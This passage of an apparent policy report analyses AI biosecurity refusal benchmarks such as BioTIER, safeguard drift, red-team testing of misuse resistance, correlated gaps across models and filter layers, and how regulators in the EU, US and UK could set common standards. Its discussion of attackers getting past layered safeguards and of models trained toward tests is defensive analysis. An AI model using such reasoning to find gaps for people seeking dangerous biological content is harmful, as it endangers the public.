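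The decreases are harder to interpret. Marshall and colleagues found that each model's changes were spread broadly over the themes in both risky tiers. If OpenAI had decided to open one area of dual-use research to the public, GPT-5.5's new answers should have been concentrated in that area. The pattern looks more like a filter or the model itself becoming less restrictive in general than like a new policy on particular content. But it doesn't show whether OpenAI intended the change, or whether it tightened something else to compensate. Under GovAI's fifth recommendation, the company would explain how it reassesses its safeguards, which it could do with little effort by publishing a dated note with each significant change.

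Grok 4.6, a later xAI model, seems to have changed in the opposite direction. LatchBio, which helped create Wintermute and colleagues' test, reports that the version xAI now serves did much better on it than earlier versions with the same name. It was the only model to refuse more than half of the tasks with hidden hazards while completing more than half of the routine ones, whichever agent program LatchBio used. Nearly all of its refusals came from the model's own reasoning, which is better evidence that reasoning can improve refusals than the test's first results were. Such refusals should carry over to other platforms more easily than a separate filter does. But LatchBio's claim that Grok is the best model overall rests on a weighted sum of the two scores, so different weights could produce a different winner.

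A safeguard score therefore needs a date, and someone has to repeat the test. If changes happen at random times, a change will go unnoticed for an average of 15 days with tests every 30 days, or six months with yearly tests. SecureBio plans to update its public tracker regularly as new models come out, but a schedule tied to new releases could miss changes to older models that people still use. All four models in the repeat test were already on the market, so a check made only at launch would have missed every change that test found.

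Testers also need to measure rival models at about the same time. Refusal tests take few resources to run. For example, one run of BioTIER uses 5,420 short exchanges per model, and other models do most of the grading.

### Resistance to deliberate misuse

BioTIER, like any test made up of single, straightforward questions, doesn't measure how well safeguards resist someone determined to get around them. Developers therefore have to test resistance separately and report the results, as GovAI asks in its second recommendation. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that resistance varies greatly by company and by type of risk, so a strong result in another field, such as cybersecurity, is little evidence of strong safeguards in biology.

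Results of this kind are difficult to compare because they depend on how hard the testers tried. "Our testers did not succeed" could describe an afternoon's work by one employee or months of work by outside specialists. The number of attempts also matters. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 300 failures, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 1%. It ignores the fact that real attackers learn from their failures. A useful report would include the testers' time, expertise and access, and the number of attempts they made. The testers and the developer can keep the methods themselves private.

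GovAI also wants companies to report how a model performs after someone has bypassed its safeguards. If two models' safeguards are equally easy to bypass, but one model then scores 52% on a virology test and the other 25%, the breach of the first is more serious. A company could also report that its safeguards are fairly weak because its model has little dangerous capability, and these results would let readers check that claim.

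Most companies rely on several layers of safeguards, such as refusal training, filters and account monitoring. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) recommends testing them separately and together. Separate tests identify the weak component, while combined tests can reveal problems that arise only when the parts interact. For example, if a filter misses 10% of dangerous requests and the model fails to refuse 20%, 2% will get past both, provided the two fail independently. If they react to the same features of a request, they will tend to miss the same ones, and up to 10% could get through. A reader can't tell from two separate test results which figure is closer to the truth.

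### Combining the evidence into safeguard levels

Current evaluations mostly examine the model and neglect controls such as account checks and monitoring after release. GovAI sketches a broader framework that would cover both and combine the results into "safeguard levels", which would help judge whether a deployment is adequately protected against a given kind of attacker.

Specifying the attacker is the most valuable part of the idea. A deployment with strict filters, anonymous accounts and no monitoring may be enough to stop a novice who gives up after a few refusals. One with looser filters, verified users and close monitoring may do better against an organised group that keeps trying for months. According to the Frontier Model Forum, monitoring can identify people who systematically gather information for a weapon even when no single question triggers a filter. Neither deployment is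 safer in general, so each would need one level for novices and another for organised groups.

Comparisons of developers' safeguards depend on how assessors combine the results for each layer. If they average the results, excellent filters could make up for missing account checks, even if an attacker needs only a false name to get in. Rating a developer by its weakest layer avoids this, but would penalise it for a weakness that another layer fully covers. Assessors would do better to follow a particular attacker through the whole system and ask which layer, if any, would stop them. This takes more judgement than a formula, and two assessors might reach different answers.

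Some layers are also much harder for outsiders to test. Anyone with an account can see whether a model refuses a question, but only the company can see whether its staff noticed the account and how they responded. An evaluator would need access to company records, or permission to run test accounts without warning the monitoring team. Some safeguards would also distort the public tests. The Forum lists an experimental technique in which a system covertly gives a suspicious user slow or useless answers. BioTIER doesn't check whether answers are correct, so it could count those answers as failures of the safeguard.

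Labeling a deployment "adequate" requires deciding how much dual-use risk to accept, which Wintermute and colleagues regard as a value judgment that no benchmark can settle. If developers publish the underlying results alongside the level, a university most concerned with access to research and a government most concerned with rare catastrophes can use the same evidence to set different thresholds for acceptable risk.

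## Could a common standard make every developer miss the same danger?

If every developer restricted the same topics and used the same tests, they could all miss a dangerous topic that was absent from both. Marshall and colleagues call this a shared blind spot and warn that uniform approaches could create one. Their results already include one, although developers have no common standard yet.

### A topic that nearly every model answers

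Of the 52 models, 36 answered all 12 prompts on one theme in BioTIER's highest-risk tier, and none consistently refused more than half. A model counts as answering a prompt if it did so in at least four of ten runs. Marshall and colleagues withhold the theme's name for safety reasons and label it CA-1.

| Model | Risky prompts refused, whole test | Errors on CA-1 | CA-1's share of the model's errors |
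|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 6 of 12 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 9 of 12 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 10 of 12 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 10 of 12 | 42% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 11 of 12 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | 9 of 12 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 12 of 12 | 3% |

CA-1 makes up 3% of the risky prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 answers nearly everything, so CA-1 accounts for about the same share of its errors. But the four strictest models made 42–45% of their errors on this theme. Claude Opus 4.8 made errors on 83% of the CA-1 prompts, compared with 3% (12 of 386) of the others.

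The scores don't show why. The developers' rules may leave the topic out, or their filters may fail to recognise it. Developers may have considered the topic and decided it was safe to discuss, in which case they disagree with SecureBio's specialists rather than having a blind spot. SecureBio could find out by asking each developer, in confidence, whether its written rules cover the topic.

Either way, the developers ended up with the same gap separately, so common rules can't be the only cause of such gaps. It also took a shared test to find this one, because a developer that had left the topic out of its rules would probably have left it out of its own tests too. But BioTIER could also leave out a danger that its specialists didn't think of, and a model could then score 100% and still answer every question about that danger.

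### Three ways to miss the same danger

**The definition omits the danger.** Developers build several safeguards from one definition, so an omission affects all of them. They don't train the filter to catch the missing topic, they may reward the model for answering questions about it, and their testers don't ask about it. A definition can also gain new uses, as when SecureBio uses BioTIER's restricted categories to help decide what to remove from its own public reports. SecureBio may also consult academics, civil society and governments, which gives it a chance to notice something missing from BioTIER.

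**Developers train towards the same test.** A developer that has the questions can teach its model to refuse those and little else, even without intending to cheat. A team that tracks one score will fix whatever lowers it, and several teams that track the same score will neglect the same things. An overall score can also hide a complete failure on one topic. A model that refused every risky BioTIER prompt except the 12 in CA-1 would score 97%, higher than any of the 52 models.

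**Developers' models and filters learn from similar data.** The models learn from much of the same public text, so developers with different rules and tests may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern continues, developers' mistakes will become more alike as their models improve.

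Using random picking as the baseline can overstate how much models have in common, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Two models could both choose a badly worded option without having learned anything in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by checking how often other models choose the same wrong answer to each question. It also links shared failures to similarities in how the models were produced.

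*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts would cut the variance of the error by two-thirds if their errors were independent, but by only about 15% at a correlation of 0.77.

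None of these studies measured refusals, but their results matter because developers use language models to build safeguards, as O'Brien and colleagues did for their training-data filter and Reflection AI did for Beam's refusal training. If those language models miss a danger, the safeguards may miss it too, and adding a second model from another company might not help much.

Kim and colleagues found a related problem when one model grades another. The grader tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake. BioTIER's three grading models are less exposed to this problem because they don't assess whether an answer is correct or dangerous.

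The weaknesses that Alexanian and colleagues describe in DNA screening tools are often shared in the same way.

### When it helps to fail alike

Whether shared failures make an attacker's task easier depends on what the attacker has to do. Suppose that four rival models each answer 10% of dangerous requests, and an attacker can try all of them. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one model answers a given request is

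1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

If all four fail on exactly the same requests, the chance is only 10%, because trying another model never helps. This is how a shared definition helps against model shopping.

Now suppose that the attacker has to get past three successive barriers in one product: a filter on the question, the model's own refusal and a filter on the answer. Each barrier misses 10% of dangerous requests. If the barriers fail independently, the chance that a request gets through is

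0.1³ = 0.1%

If they all miss the same requests, the chance is 10%, and the second and third barriers add nothing.

Real attackers face both situations, since they can try several rival models and each model has several barriers. The table gives the chance of getting an answer from at least one of four models that each have three barriers.

| | Barriers within a model fail independently | Barriers within a model miss the same requests |
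|---|---|---|
| The four models fail independently | 0.4% | 34% |
| The four models fail on the same requests | 0.1% | 10% |

Making the rival models alike reduces the risk by a factor of about three or four, but making the barriers alike increases it by a factor of about 90 to 100. On these numbers, developers should restrict the same content but build each barrier differently. For instance, a filter could check for restricted topics while staff monitor accounts for suspicious patterns of questions.

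Real safeguards will be somewhere between the independent and identical cases. BioTIER suggests that rival models' gaps already overlap heavily, so a shared definition would probably help less than the fall from 34% to 10% implies.

The table also covers only mistakes in *applying* a definition. If the definition itself leaves out a topic, developers may build every barrier in every model to allow requests about it. Those requests then succeed almost every time, however many barriers there are.

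Identical gaps are also harder to notice. If four models fail independently and one of them answers a dangerous request, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of the other three refuses it. Anyone who compares the models will see the disagreement and can investigate, whereas four models with the same gap would all answer the request. Different gaps may therefore get fixed sooner, so the comparison of 34% with 10% is too favourable to uniformity over the long run.

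Uniformity can also harm legitimate users. If four models each wrongly refuse 10% of harmless questions, and do so independently, a biologist asking one of those questions has a 0.01% chance of being refused by all four. If the models wrongly refuse the same questions, the chance is 10%. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar effect in hiring. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. Around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each firm had picked interviewees at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but an applicant whom the models misjudged would have had few other firms to try.

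### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Under a shared definition, each company would still build its own filters, so the companies might make different mistakes. Software engineers once hoped for the same thing when they proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions together and accepting the majority's answer. This would make a system very reliable if the versions failed independently.

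Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. In 1984, the researchers ran each version on a million randomly generated cases and compared its results with a trusted version's.

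Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected with great confidence the hypothesis that the failures were independent.

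About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Programs from different universities also shared failures. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They didn't blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment.

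The programs were short and written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other applications. Supporters of the method later argued that better development practices could keep failures independent. But given the experiment, it is risky to assume that separate companies will make different mistakes, even when they work from a flawless definition. Borderline cases between harmless and dangerous biology are a likely place for shared mistakes.

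Economists and computer scientists have studied a different problem, in which everyone adopts the same decision-making tool because it is better than what they had before. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, who has accuracy θ_H, or with an algorithm available to both firms, which has accuracy θ_A.

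Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, for any human accuracy θ_H there is a higher algorithm accuracy θ_A that produces a paradox. Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, but the two would hire better people overall if both used their own evaluators. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the next person on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first choice, whereas a separate evaluator would give it a fresh judgement. The paradox disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, since a perfect ranking gives the firms the two best candidates.

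The theorem doesn't apply directly to dangerous biological content, because its two firms compete for the same candidates, whereas one developer's refusal doesn't stop another from refusing the same question. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much overall welfare the market can lose, and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk in its model.

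A tool can improve each part of a system and still make the whole worse. Suppose a developer has three independent barriers, each of which misses 10% of dangerous requests, and replaces them with three copies of a filter that misses 5%. Each barrier now misses half as many requests, but all three miss the same ones, so 5% of dangerous requests get through instead of 0.1%. A developer that adopts a shared filter should add it to its existing safeguards instead of replacing them.

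### What happened with terrorist content

Technology companies already have experience with a shared minimum for terrorist content. In 2017, the founding members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) set up a database of *hashes*, digital fingerprints from which nobody can reconstruct the original image or video. When one company removes terrorist material, it can add the hash to the database, and other companies can search their own platforms for matches.

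The companies had no agreed definition of terrorism, so they limited the database to material from organisations on a United Nations sanctions list, such as al-Qaeda, the Taliban and the Islamic State, according to *Broadening the GIFCT Hash-Sharing Database Taxonomy* (GIFCT, 2021). By July 2021, the database covered about 320,000 distinct images and videos. About 93% fell under the UN list, and the rest came from three attacks for which the companies had made exceptions.

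This scope left out the manifestos of the far-right attackers who killed people in Norway in 2011 and in Christchurch and El Paso in 2019, because none of the three belonged to a listed organisation. The El Paso attacker had named the Christchurch manifesto as an inspiration. Listing more organisations would not have been enough to include the manifestos, because the database accepted only images and videos, and manifestos usually circulate as PDFs. A biological definition written only for prose could similarly miss a dangerous sequence in an attached file.

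A critique published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2021) argues that reliance on the UN's criteria built a systematic bias into the database. The criteria largely neglected violent extremism that didn't count as terrorism, and they covered only people who had already acted. A list of known pathogens has a similar weakness, since it can't include a threat that nobody has seen yet.

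GIFCT has widened the rules several times, starting with an exception in 2019 prompted by the Christchurch attack. GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (December 2022) also admits attackers' manifestos and terrorist groups' branded publications. Manifestos took about five years to enter the written rules. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* later led to further changes, planned for 2025.

A broader definition would have caused other problems. Companies told GIFCT that government lists were open to political bias, but that rules about behaviour were hard to define. Instructions for making explosives, for instance, are legal and ordinary on many forums about hunting, military training or fireworks. AI developers will face the same choice between a list that is easy to agree on and a broader rule that is harder to apply. Like the UN list, the US list of select agents is easy to agree on but leaves out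 much of the danger.

Companies could still act against material that the narrow database left out. GIFCT lets members keep their own policies and decide how to use the hashes, so any company could remove a manifesto under its own rules, but it got no warning from other members through the database. The lack of warning matters most for companies without their own specialists, some of which, according to GIFCT, tackle only the most obvious material. A small AI developer with no biosecurity staff could be in the same position, with the shared minimum as its only protection.

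### Which remedies would help

Held-out questions are the most direct defence against training towards a test. SecureBio keeps some tasks private, regularly runs models on them and compares the results with those from the tasks it shares. It also puts canary strings (distinctive markers) in its tests, checks whether any tasks have leaked publicly, and forbids companies to train on any part of the tests.

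The held-out set has to be large enough to distinguish a real gap from luck. Suppose a model refuses 95% of the shared prompts but only 80% of the held-out ones. With 100 held-out prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the gap probably isn't luck. With 20 prompts, the margin is about 18 points, so it could be. Held-out prompts also can't reveal a missing topic if the same people wrote them from the same categories as the shared prompts.

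SecureBio also gives companies only overall scores, so that they can't train on individual tasks. This prevents the blind spots such training could create but may prolong others, because a company told only that its model scored 95% won't discover that most of the failures were on CA-1. Testers could solve this by privately telling each company which themes its model failed on, without revealing the prompts.

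Using varied testers is the best way to find a topic that the definition omits. SecureBio wrote BioTIER, the Virology Capabilities Test and *ABC-Bench*, so if its specialists overlook a danger, several of the field's main tests may overlook it too. If each tester has a 70% chance of noticing a particular gap, there is a 97% chance that at least one of three independent testers will notice it, but three who work from the same categories may do no better than one. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that choosing testers from different institutions isn't enough. Testers with different specialties who list dangers themselves before reading the shared definition would probably differ more in what they overlook.

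Their methods should also differ, and should cover the long conversations and other languages that BioTIER leaves out. Results from different methods are harder to compare, however. A sensible compromise would be to use a common test for rankings and a changing set of outside tests to look for gaps, without trying to turn the outside tests into a score.

Developers' own tests have an advantage over outside ones because developers can see what people ask their models. A company might notice a series of worrying questions that no category covers. It could also run two filters built in different ways and have a person review any case where they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system based on the same principle, in which two programs controlled the signals and a signal turned red whenever they disagreed. But such tests are expensive, and a company gets little public credit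 for looking beyond the minimum. It may also keep what it finds to itself, which leaves its rivals with the same gap.

Scheduled revisions give people regular chances to correct the definition, but someone still has to find the gap and persuade the others to close it. GIFCT's critics had described the problem with the UN list by May 2021, well before manifestos appeared in the December 2022 rules. AI developers could shorten this delay by agreeing in advance on who may propose a missing topic and how soon the group must decide. They could also ask people who didn't work on the previous version to look for omissions before each new one.

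When someone finds a gap that several developers share, coordinated disclosure lets all of them fix it before the details become public. Makers of DNA screening tools already do this. Alexanian and colleagues report that members of the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which maintains the shared definition of dangerous sequences, have taken part in several coordinated responses. The members have also written data-sharing agreements modelled on cybersecurity practice and are setting up a permanent working group.

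For AI, timing would matter as much as secrecy. If one company began to refuse questions on a topic that its rivals still answered, anyone comparing the models could work out the gap it had fixed and use a rival's model instead. The companies would need to make the change at about the same time. They would also have to decide how many people to tell, since each extra person could leak the gap. The details may have to stay private for as long as people use older open-weight models, whose gaps developers can't fix.

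## Who could make a common standard apply to every developer?

A definition written by specialists has no force until developers adopt it or a government requires it. As of early December 2026, no law or official body in the European Union, the United States or Britain specified which biological information a general-purpose model must withhold, and none required every developer to use the same test. The binding rules mostly require companies to document precautions they choose themselves.

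| Body or law | Fixes a definition of dangerous content? | Fixes a test? | Requires disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | No | No, but the Code sets quality rules for tests | Yes, mainly to the regulator |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No | No, though it runs its own tests | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | No, but companies promise outside audits | No |
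| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Yes |
| Illinois' SB 315 | No | No, but independent audits start in 2028 | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No, though it runs its own tests | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | No | No |
| NTI and Concordia AI working group | No | No | No, but it plans a voluntary template |

### What the European Union can enforce

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act covers companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), companies with the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including biological incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request technical documents, test models itself, order corrections and issue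 fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in much of the Act's detail. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X, which offers Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers biology. Meta did not sign but still has to obey the Act.

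The Code treats biological misuse as a risk for companies to manage and doesn't list content that models should withhold. Its appendices, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describe the risk as enabling attacks or accidents, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry". "Significantly" is as open to interpretation here as in the developers' own policies. Each signatory also defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Filters and refusal training appear only as examples of safeguards. Two companies could therefore restrict different topics and both comply.

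The Code doesn't specify a test either. It requires evaluators to match likely attackers' skill at eliciting a model's abilities, and gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. Companies must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or they search and find nobody qualified. These rules should make elicitation more consistent, but companies can follow them and still use different questions, answer formats and human baselines. GovAI found in October that such differences remained.

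The disclosure rules go much further. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office its evaluation results, an account of how it elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also list the topics it intends the model to refuse.

The AI Office could compare these lists to find topics that some companies restrict and others don't. It could also check whether the companies' rules leave out CA-1, the unnamed BioTIER theme on which most models answered every question. However, a list that only mentions "biological weapons" would be too vague to help. The Code also doesn't require companies to publish more than a summary of what they send.

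The Code may offer a way to introduce a shared definition without new legislation. It requires safeguards to be "appropriate". Under its glossary, one way to meet that standard is to follow best practice, meaning what providers accept as the best way to manage a risk. If most providers adopted a shared definition, the AI Office could ask the others to justify a weaker one. This is a generous reading, and a company's lawyers would surely dispute it. The same argument could support a limit on over-refusal, since the Code also calls for reducing biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

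The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, who have to cover cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control as well as biology (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent experts supports it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some covered security, monitoring and independent evaluations, and that the Office can test a model itself if the answers are inadequate. By November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from the same month. Its signatories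 complain that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to check them.

### Disclosure and voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

The US government tests models mainly on a voluntary basis, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In June 2026 the president also ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to review models before release.

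The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary too. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls in areas including biosecurity, a team to check those controls, an independent auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single testing method and creates no common auditor. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that it has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results.

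The auditors assess whether a company's controls work as intended. If a company never intended to restrict a dangerous topic, its filter could let through every question on that topic and still pass the audit. A shared definition would give auditors an external standard to check against. The signatories could adopt a definition at the regular meetings they have agreed to hold to establish standards, but the accord doesn't commit them to doing so. Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, argues that voluntary safeguards aren't enough and that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action before a crisis (Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*).

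Some American states have gone further. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements from 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. None of these laws lists content that models must withhold.

California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The exclusion would probably cover a published method that a model repeats, even if SecureBio's specialists would want the model to refuse. It might not cover a usable plan that a model assembles from dozens of papers, because nobody has published the plan.

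Congress may bring these state laws under a federal one. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most capable models to publish risk plans, report incidents and accept review by independent organisations, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for those plans, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. Those requirements could conceivably include a minimum definition of dangerous biological content, although the summary describes the official's authority as narrow.

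The bill was still changing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that a revised version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Federal law would then set a shared minimum, and states could require more. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and if the bill hasn't passed by then, someone will have to introduce it again.

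Britain's government also depends on companies' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute has considerable expertise, and its researchers helped build the training-data filter described in *Deep Ignorance*. But it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

### Who belongs to the voluntary bodies

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry body best placed to write a common rule. Its *AI-Bio Workstream* lists common approaches to biological thresholds among the group's aims, and describes drawing on both members' biosecurity specialists and outside scientists. Its members could compare their internal rules in private, which matters because the Forum publishes biological material only after expert review.

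But the Forum does not include every developer. Its 2025 comparison of thresholds covered six companies, all American or American-owned, and none of them makes the most permissive model in BioTIER. If the Forum's members adopted a strict minimum, DeepSeek could ignore it. The members also have little reason to write a minimum that they would struggle to meet.

The working group convened by NTI and Concordia AI includes evaluators from China, so it spans the most important national divide, the one between the United States and China. But NTI rules out certifying models, endorsing companies' safety frameworks or using non-public data, so the group could not check whether developers in either country had followed a shared rule.

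### What strictness costs a company

A company that refuses a scientist's question may lose a customer, while the public gets most of the benefit if the refusal prevents harm. Suppose two companies, A and B, each have 100 customers who work in biology. If only one company answers questions about dual-use research, 20 of the other's customers switch to it. The table shows how many customers A ends up with.

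| | B answers | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A answers | 100 | 120 |
| A refuses | 80 | 100 |

A has 20 more customers if it answers, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both have a reason to answer. But if both refuse, each still has 100 customers, so neither company would lose business under a rule that binds both.

This changes if a third developer, which the rule doesn't cover, offers an equally good open-weight model. When A and B both refuse, each loses 20 customers to the third developer and keeps 80. Both would be better off without the rule. So a standard that doesn't cover a capable rival also gives companies less reason to sign.

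How many customers would switch is unclear. The number would probably be close to zero if the minimum covered only the narrow catastrophic tier, and higher if it were broader, particularly if clumsy filters also blocked harmless questions. Companies also have reasons to be strict, such as avoiding a scandal.

Strict developers may also gain from a rule that resembles their current practice, since their rivals would have to pay to catch up. This gives smaller companies one reason to be suspicious. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objects to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". A developer with ten employees can't build the same filters as Google, so a shared minimum would be fairer if it came with free, tested tools.

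### Whether rivals may agree on what to withhold

A shared minimum could also be an agreement between competitors about what their products won't do. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pact to slow AI development could count as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing legal protections, such as those for joint research, only partly cover such a pact.

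An agreement limited to the narrow catastrophic tier would restrict much less, and lawful customers would lose almost nothing. One that also covered dual-use research would be harder to justify. Shared approval for verified scientists may carry the most legal risk, since one company's rejection could shut a researcher out of every leading model. The researcher could then complain that competing developers had jointly refused to serve them.

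American officials have been sceptical that AI companies need an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. Anthropic's chief executive asked for a narrow waiver in September, but OpenAI's top lobbyist thought the company could discuss safety with Anthropic and Google without one.

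Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a more encouraging precedent from 2014, when the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Telling rivals about a newly discovered gap in biological filters looks similar. But the statement doesn't necessarily cover coordination on what products can do, and a joint promise to refuse certain requests is closer to that kind of coordination.

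A proposed law would clearly help AI companies warn each other about gaps, but it too might not protect an agreement to withhold the same content. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff want to let AI companies share information about biological threats without breaching competition law. Bloomberg's source said the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating in November.

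Uncertainty about competition law probably discourages companies more than any outright ban does. The US authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, had not replaced them by the summer of 2026. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a planned collaboration in advance.

They could also reduce the risk by having an independent body publish the definition, letting any developer help write it, and leaving each company to decide separately whether to adopt it. But the freedom to decline, which makes this arrangement legally safer, also makes it easier for a permissive company to stay out. A law requiring the minimum would avoid both problems, because companies would be following a government's rule rather than an agreement among themselves.

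### Industry, government or an independent body

| Who leads | Expertise | Legitimacy | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Strong on models and how people use them | Weak, since companies write their own rules | Fast where members agree | Members |
| Government | Uneven | Strongest | Slow | Every company in its market |
| Independent body | Strong on biology, but needs access to models | Depends on its funding and members | Moderate | Whoever adopts its rules |

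Experience with terrorist content and synthetic DNA supports most of these ratings. Technology companies took years to widen the rules of their shared database, even though they controlled it. Governments left the definition of dangerous DNA to a consortium, which can't make any company follow it.

A sensible arrangement would be for an independent body to write the definition and for governments to require companies to use it. Regulators wouldn't need to employ dozens of virologists, and companies couldn't opt out. But a law that refers to one fixed edition will soon be out of date, and if it automatically adopts every new edition, private experts can change companies' legal duties without a vote by elected representatives. A regulator could instead approve each edition after a short consultation, with a faster procedure for closing urgent gaps.

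In the United States, a law that barred models from providing certain information would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, especially if the information was already published. American legislators may therefore find disclosure laws more attractive than content rules, even well-defined ones.

### Reaching the developers of open-weight models

An open-weight developer has to meet a standard before release, because no regulator can recall the copies afterwards. The EU's Code already calls for safeguards that withstand fine-tuning and suit the way a company distributes its model, and it suggests, among other measures, keeping the parameters private at first. Refusal training that someone can easily remove would be unlikely to meet that standard.

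But the Act's stricter duties apply only to models that pose "systemic risk", by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer that trains a capable model with less computing power could fall below that threshold. A company could also decide not to offer its model in the EU, and people elsewhere would still download it and pass it on.

Many of the permissive open-weight models in BioTIER come from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, over which the Chinese government has the most direct power. Uuk reports that the EU is pursuing global AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and China belongs to the last two. China and the EU could cover most of these developers without a joint regulator if each required the same minimum before release. They would still have to agree on the text of that minimum, which the NTI group has no mandate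 to write.
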